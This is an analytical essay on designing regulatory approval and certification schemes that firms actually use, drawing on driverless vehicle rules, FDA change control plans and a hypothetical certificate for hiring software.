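Edelman proposes making certifiers liable if they negligently certify an untrustworthy site. At present, a certifier is paid only if it approves the site. But *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, shows in a theoretical model that more liability for certifiers can reduce outsiders' trust if organisations have to buy certification whatever it costs. In the same model, holding organisations liable for their own false statements strongly deters such statements and increases trust.

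PIP went bankrupt and couldn't compensate its customers, which shows the limits of relying on the organisation alone. Many women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but must act if it has evidence that a device may not comply. The court left liability to national law. In 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light, an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The risk of such a claim gives certifiers a reason to check invoices, but only a weak one, because any penalty is uncertain and may come years later.

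Edelman suggests that certifiers should have to publish complaints about the sites they certify, as the American government does for airlines. A failure rate alone is less informative. TRUSTe's 12 per cent failure rate could mean that it was lenient, that it helped most applicants reach the standard, or that bad sites didn't apply. Readers would also need to know why applicants failed and how often certified sites later got into trouble.

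Naming failed applicants would reveal more, but certifiers have reasons not to. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, point out that sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection, so they would find a certifier more attractive if it kept failures secret. Secrecy also lets a company that fails with a strict certifier go to an easier one without its customers finding out. If certifiers had to name failures, some of those companies would be caught, but some honest companies with borderline products would also not apply.

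Euro NCAP avoids this trade-off because it can test a car without the maker's permission and publish a bad result. A carmaker with a dangerous model therefore can't protect its reputation by refusing to take part.

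## How can an approval regime be designed so that firms use it?

Unlike Euro NCAP, most approval bodies have to wait for firms to apply. If none do, the right measure depends on what is stopping them. Many of the measures below are new or untried, so the case for them is less certain than the explanation of why regimes go unused.

### Too little to gain

An approval is worth more if other countries accept it. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international requirements for fully driverless vehicles. The requirements are in two texts under separate treaties, though most news reports described a single regulation. Only one of the texts requires countries to accept each other's approvals.

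UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties accept each other's approvals as proof that a vehicle meets their national law (European Commission, 2025). If Germany approved a robotaxi's driving system under the regulation, Japan would not need to test it again. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China. This regulation aligns the technical requirements, but each country writes them into its own law and checks compliance in its own way.

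The maker must run an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles after sale. It must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by tests and simulation, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027. The estimate of about one month in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) is inconsistent with the notice.

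Even then, traffic rules may not allow a recognised vehicle on the road. Few EU states have rules that allow highly automated vehicles, according to a reply to a member of the European Parliament published by EFA (2026), the European driving schools' association. Luxembourg's government presented its bill only in June, as Chronicle.lu (2026) reported. The lack of such rules also shrank the market for automated lane keeping, and the carmakers' association OICA has asked for the rules on use to be harmonised further, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China is also writing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, as Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported. A system built to the global regulation might therefore need changes before its maker could sell it there.

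Under mutual recognition, one lenient authority can let a weak product into every country that accepts its approvals. Governments therefore need a way to challenge each other's decisions and to share what they learn from vehicles in service.

Higher volume limits also make approval more valuable. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) updated the EU's rules for driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the update removed the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The Commission started with valet parking because the technology was ready for mass production and new UN rules on steering and braking covered it, according to draft recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. Robotaxis and driverless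 buses still face the limit.

Suppose a robotaxi costs €150 million to develop and prove safe, and each vehicle sold contributes €20,000 towards that sum. The maker needs to sell 7,500 vehicles to recover the cost, which takes five years at the present limit. Abolishing the limit at once would shorten that time, but it would also put any fault the vehicles share on far more roads before anyone noticed it.

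A reasonable compromise would be to raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulates. If each of 1,500 vehicles covers 60,000 km a year, the fleet drives 90 million km in its first year. At roughly the German rate of four deaths per billion kilometres, human drivers would be involved in 0.36 deaths over that distance, so a year without a death would be almost no evidence that the fleet is safer. But at roughly 500 injuries per billion kilometres, human drivers would be involved in about 45 injuries. If the fleet were involved in only 20, regulators would have good reason to raise the limit, as long as the comparison was with human drivers on similar roads.

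On 8 June, 18 EU member states also signed a declaration on shared cross-border testbeds for driverless vehicles, according to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). It covers public transport, freight and logistics. Germany, France and Luxembourg drafted the non-binding text, according to electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026). A note from the Council of the EU (2026) describes the declaration as a framework for cooperation on harmonisation and interoperability. Financial regulators also cooperated on their international sandbox, but each country kept its own criteria, and only two of 38 applicants reached a live test. The declaration will have made progress when one country accepts another's test permit.

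| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | governments can still object | end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth object |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | adopted in June | when each country puts it into national law |
| No volume limit for valet parking in the EU | in force | 24 March 2026 |
| Complete EU rules for Level 4 | Commission intention | completion planned by 2027 |
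| Cross-border testbeds | non-binding declaration | no legal effect |
| EU simplification of vehicle rules | Parliament due to vote in December | after Parliament and the member states agree |

Commission officials presented the plan to complete the Level 4 rules at an event described in Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles*. The proposed simplification law would not raise the limit for driverless vehicles. Its articles, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), deal with matters such as tachographs, noise and emissions tests.

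Governments can also create demand for approval by buying approved products. British suppliers get Cyber Essentials partly because central government contracts require it. A German city could pay a higher rate per kilometre for a night bus once the vehicle has an operating permit. If the city required bidders to have the permit already, it might get no bids, so it would do better to give the winner a year or two to obtain one. Under EU procurement law, public buyers that ask for a particular label must accept equivalent proof, which protects suppliers that hold a different certificate.

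### Too much uncertainty

Germany's 2024 guideline on operating areas contains a standard application form and a detailed catalogue for assessing the vehicle's abilities, according to AustriaTech's *Guideline for operational area approval in Germany published* (2024). The form lists what applicants must submit about the vehicle, the area and the technical supervision. It should save work for applicants and authorities, but it has not brought any operator into regular service. One reason is that an operator has no use for an approved area until a vehicle has an operating permit. The states may also depart from the guideline.

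*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, proposes making an updated guideline binding and adding deadlines. The KBA would share its data on each approved vehicle with the states through a digital platform, and would eventually approve operating areas itself after consulting them. Central approval would end the differences between the sixteen states. But the KBA, based in Flensburg, knows less than local officials about a difficult junction in Stuttgart, for example, so it would have to take what it heard in the consultation seriously.

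The wording of the German ordinance creates some uncertainty. The KBA may grant an operating permit only if the vehicle neither impairs traffic nor endangers anybody's life or health. No vehicle could meet that test if the KBA took it literally. Bitkom wants to replace it with the absence of unreasonable risk, the standard used in the UN rules and elsewhere in the ordinance. This is one of Bitkom's best suggestions, although a developer would still need to know how much risk is unreasonable.

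The UN rules have a similar weakness. They rely more on the safety case than on fixed tests with pass marks, so they can accommodate unforeseen designs, but a developer cannot look up the score it needs. In November the UN working party submitted guidance on how to supply evidence and how authorities can apply the rules consistently, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Published decisions would help even more, because applicants could see which arguments had persuaded an authority. But if every test scenario is public, developers may train their systems for those scenarios and neglect others. An authority can reduce this problem by publishing its methods and pass marks while keeping some scenarios secret.

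Binding deadlines reduce firms' losses from delay. If the authority misses one, refunding part of the fee and explaining the delay in writing is safer than automatic approval, which would expose road users to risks the authority hasn't finished assessing. Even modest deadlines can distort decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it had approved at other times. An authority should therefore set deadlines only after hiring enough staff to meet them, and should be able to pause them when evidence is missing.

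The authority should offer firms early meetings, which cost less than a failed application. The FDA offers them to device makers for free and aims to send written feedback within about 70 days. A maker can ask whether its planned trial is large enough before paying for it. Officials who helped plan a firm's evidence may be reluctant to reject it, so a different team should make the final decision. The authority should also publish anonymised answers so that newcomers can learn what large firms learn from frequent meetings.

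A government can also pay for the first case. In the earlier example of four firms waiting for each other, the first applicant expected to lose €8.2 million, while each of the others would gain €6.6 million if it succeeded. A government could cover the first applicant's expected loss on condition that the applicant published its evidence and the authority published its reasons. If the first application succeeded, the government could charge each of the three later applicants €4.6 million. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected income is 0.6 × 3 × 4.6, or about €8.3 million, which covers the subsidy, and the later applicants still gain €2 million each.

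Spain's AI sandbox comes closest to this, since the authority turned its work with the first 12 systems into guidance for everyone. But a government may subsidize a firm that would have applied anyway, or one whose product is so unusual that other firms can't learn from it. An open competition for the subsidy would reduce the first risk. Getting a firm to agree to publish its evidence is harder, because part of it may be a trade secret.

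### Products that change

Makers of medical devices can send the FDA plans for future software changes, called predetermined change control plans. For example, a company that sells a program for finding strokes in brain scans could submit one if it expects hospitals to buy new scanners.

1. The company lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the program on images from two new kinds of scanner.
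2. It writes a protocol for each change. This specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and how hospitals will learn of the update.
3. It assesses the risks of each change and of all of them together. Better results on new scanners, for example, might come with worse results on old ones.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the ordinary application and authorises it with the device.
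5. When the new scanners arrive, the company follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company releases it without another application and keeps the records.
6. If the version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours as well, goes through the usual rules and may need a new application.

The company avoids a wait for each update, and the FDA gets to set the test before anyone knows the result. To guard against gradual decline, the law requires any company that later uses the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version changed under the plan.

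Repeated attempts are a subtler danger. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. If the company keeps retraining and tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The protocol should therefore limit the attempts or require the company to report all of them. It should also require fresh test data, because a company that keeps using the same scans will gradually fit its program to them.

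German law has no change control plan for driverless vehicles. Changes to an approved vehicle need the KBA's permission before use, and Bitkom fears that this could cover every software update. It proposes sorting updates by their relevance to the approval, as an official 2023 leaflet already does for manufacturers' software changes in general. For example, a comfort update would need only a log entry, while a move from city streets to motorways would need a new assessment. A change control plan could cover the updates in between, for example by letting a maker retrain its road-sign recognition under an agreed test.

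### From testing to full approval

A firm with a German test permit normally has to keep a responsible person physically present. It therefore can't find out until regular service how passengers behave without that person, or whether its remote staff can cope alone.

Bitkom proposes to close this gap in two steps. First, a firm whose vehicle already has an operating permit could test it with passengers and no driver or supervisor on board while the state considers the operating area. Later, the KBA could allow such tests under a test permit, initially for a closed group of users. The first step is cautious because the KBA would already have examined the vehicle. But it would not help developers still gathering evidence for an operating permit, and no vehicle had one at the KBA's last count. The second step would help more firms but carries more risk.

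Bitkom also wants firms to be able to carry passengers who have not registered in advance, subject to extra monitoring. Trial volunteers are unlikely to include many people who are drunk late at night, but a robotaxi company will eventually have to deal with such passengers. Before it takes unregistered passengers, a company should show first that it can bring an empty vehicle to a safe stop and then that it can look after registered users.

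California's permit for testing without a driver provides the stage that Germany lacks. Waymo held one for almost five years before it received permission for its full San Francisco service. Every stage needs a maximum number of vehicles and an expiry date, so that a test does not become a permanent service. It also needs a stated result that entitles the firm to move to the next stage, so that a firm that does everything the authority asks knows what comes next.

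Ending duplicate checks is a simpler reform in principle. Bitkom points out that a state can commission a new examination of abilities that the KBA has already approved, and wants states to check only whether the roads are suitable. Bitkom would also delete the requirement that the vehicle not endanger people there considerably more than ordinary local traffic does. That goes too far, because a vehicle may handle traffic lights well in general but miss one on a hill where the evening sun shines directly behind it, even though neither the vehicle nor the road is unsuitable by itself. A better rule would let the state re-examine the vehicle's abilities only if it named a local feature that the KBA had not considered.

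Other duplications lack this justification. Applicants must supply extracts from driver registers that authorities could request from the KBA. Each vehicle's registration document also records its approved operating area, so an operator with 200 vehicles that added a few streets six times a year would need 1,200 amended documents, even though the vehicles had not changed. Bitkom suggests recording the area in a separate document and using a short procedure to add adjacent streets that fit the existing permit.

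Designers should be more careful with Bitkom's proposal that the KBA warn a manufacturer and give it time to respond before suspending an operating permit. Bitkom argues that a suspension can do irreparable commercial damage, but a vehicle that has just dragged a pedestrian should not keep driving while its maker prepares a response. The KBA should be able to suspend a permit at once, because letting firms enter earlier and more easily is safer if regulators can stop them quickly. The manufacturer should then get a quick appeal with a fixed deadline, which Bitkom also requests.

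### An easier route next door

Firms may not use even a well-run scheme if they can sell something similar without it. Compulsory approval is justified when a product can seriously harm people who did not choose it, buyers can't judge its safety, and assessors can find the faults that matter. Robotaxis meet all three conditions, unlike Fairtrade coffee, which meets none. A compulsory scheme also needs enough assessors, or firms will face a queue like the one for European medical device certificates.

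A milder option is to tighten the rules on the alternative. For hands-free Level 2 systems, regulators could require better driver monitoring or limit advertising more strictly. EU officials have instead been working to loosen the rules, and a draft act on Europalov would let carmakers get approval for unlimited numbers of cars with such systems. That may be sensible, because many drivers find them useful. Regulators should tighten the Level 2 rules if drivers stop watching the road, but not merely because Level 3 sells badly.

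The main objection to stricter rules is that they may remove useful products. Suppose 100 recruitment tools are on sale. Ten are faulty and would each do €1 million of harm a year, and the other 90 are each worth €300,000 a year to their users. Compulsory assessment costs €20,000 a tool and drives 20 of the sound tools off the market. Users lose €6 million, and assessing the remaining 80 tools costs €1.6 million. If assessors catch eight of the faulty tools, they prevent €8 million of harm and society gains €0.4 million, but if they catch only seven, society loses €0.6 million.

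Nobody will know such figures precisely in advance, but the example shows why the quality of the assessment matters. A government can lower the risk by starting with the most dangerous uses or with products that it buys itself. It can also charge lower fees for products that serve few people, such as instruments for newborn babies. If existing products are exempt, the exemption should end on a fixed date so that firms can't avoid assessment by keeping an old design unchanged.

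### Should an empty scheme stay open?

Before opening a scheme, a regulator can decide how long it should go without applications before the regulator suspects a problem. If each eligible firm has a 20 per cent chance of applying in a year, the chance of no applications falls below 5 per cent after 14 firm-years, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. With five eligible firms, that is just under three years. Because firms influence each other's decisions, the regulator should treat a gap that long as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

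It makes sense to keep a scheme open if products are on their way and firms have no other legal route to the market. Germany's operating permit meets both conditions, at least until Volkswagen's van is ready. Keeping the ordinance in force is little burden, and repealing it just before the first serious application would make no sense. Once broader UN and EU approvals are available, the government will have more reason to ask whether it still needs a national vehicle approval, though it will need rules for operating areas in any case.

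A scheme needs to change when eligible firms enquire and then drop out at the same point. Nevada's department identified transfer limits that kept out firms with large clients, and changing those limits would have been an easy experiment. If the regulator can wait, it should change one important feature at a time. If it cuts the fee, doubles the staff and relaxes the test in the same month, it won't know which change brought in the applications, or whether it needed to relax the test.

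A government should close a scheme if the scheme can't offer firms anything they want or if an alternative works better. If a call to the licensing office resolves most questions, the government should keep that phone service and close the sandbox. Hawaii made closure easier by setting an end date at the start. But an end date can deter firms that need years to recover their costs, so the law should let existing holders keep their approvals or move to another scheme.

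### A certificate for hiring software

Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking warehouse job applicants will be able to assess the system itself, so an outside certificate would be voluntary. New York City's experience suggests that even a legal duty would not guarantee uptake. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law requiring a yearly independent bias audit of certain hiring tools. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for published audit results at 391 employers and found them at only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke it.

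In the hypothetical scheme, public employers and large private ones demand the certificate in their tenders because rejected job applicants can sue them for discrimination. The requirement applies to any tool that affects which applications a recruiter sees first, even if its maker calls it "preparatory". A winning bidder without a certificate has 12 months to get one.

The certificate covers a particular system used to rank applicants for a particular kind of job, in named languages and countries, rather than everything the company sells. The assessor checks whether high-ranked applicants perform better at the job and whether the system treats groups differently. The assessor also gives recruiters some deliberately bad rankings to see whether they notice. Recruiters who accept almost all of them are not effectively overseeing the system.

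The test for differences between groups needs a lot of data. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.9. American agencies use 0.8 as a rough warning level. With 200 applicants in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.66 to 1.23, so the result is consistent with serious discrimination or with none. With 5,000 in each group, it runs from about 0.85 to 0.96. A small maker won't have that many applicants from one customer, so the scheme lets several customers pool their data under the assessor's control. Equal shortlisting rates would not prove that the tool works, since choosing applicants at random would produce them too.

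The maker follows a change plan for updates. It logs small fixes to the screen layout. If it retrains the system for the same jobs, the new version has to pass an agreed test on data that only the assessor holds, with no more than two attempts per update. If the maker wants the system to rank office managers or analyse video interviews, it needs a new assessment. The certificate names the current version, and customers can check its status online.

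To discourage lenient assessments, the scheme requires makers to pay into a common fund and has its administrator assign the assessor. It does not offer liability protection. The maker can use the report as evidence in its own assessment under the AI Act, but the certificate creates no legal presumption of compliance.

The maker's main gain is new business. Suppose the certificate brings in €60,000 of extra profit from tenders and saves €30,000 on answering customers' questionnaires. The maker has an 80 per cent chance of passing and faces €55,000 in application and delay costs. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 90,000 = €72,000, so it applies. If no tender required the certificate, the expected gain would be only €24,000 and the maker would not apply, even if the costs were halved to €27,500. The scheme's designers should therefore recruit buyers who will require the certificate before they recruit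 assessors.

### Figures to publish

Regulators could settle many of the arguments about empty schemes by publishing eight figures every year.

| Figure | How to count it | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible firms | firms with a product that could apply now, with the method of estimation | whether a low number of applications is surprising |
| Enquiries | each firm once, with the subject | whether firms know about the scheme |
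| Applications | new products separately from updates and renewals | how many firms think approval worthwhile |
| Withdrawals | stage reached and main reason | which requirement stops applicants |
| Decision times | median and slowest tenth, including pending cases | how much delay the authority causes |
| Approvals | new, renewed, expired and revoked | whether firms stay after they succeed |
| Products in use | vehicles, users or kilometres, depending on the product | whether approval leads to a real market |
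| Incidents | by severity and in relation to use | whether approved products are safe enough |

An authority should report pending cases alongside its average decision time, because the quick cases finish first. If it receives ten applications and decides four within three months, its average decision time is at most three months, even if the other six are still pending after a year. It should also separate its own working time from the time applicants take to answer questions, since slow replies can make a competent authority look slow.

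The authority should compare incidents relative to use, such as injuries per million kilometres. Ten injuries over 100 million kilometres is a better record than two over five million, even though it includes more injuries. A sudden rise in reported incidents may also mean that firms are reporting more honestly, so the authority should say when it changes the reporting rules and check some firms' records itself.

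When only two or three firms apply, even a total can reveal who failed. The authority can combine several years' figures or delay the details, but it should still publish a count when it is zero. For withdrawals, the authority can usually tell other firms enough by giving a short reason, such as "could not meet the cybersecurity requirement", without naming anyone.
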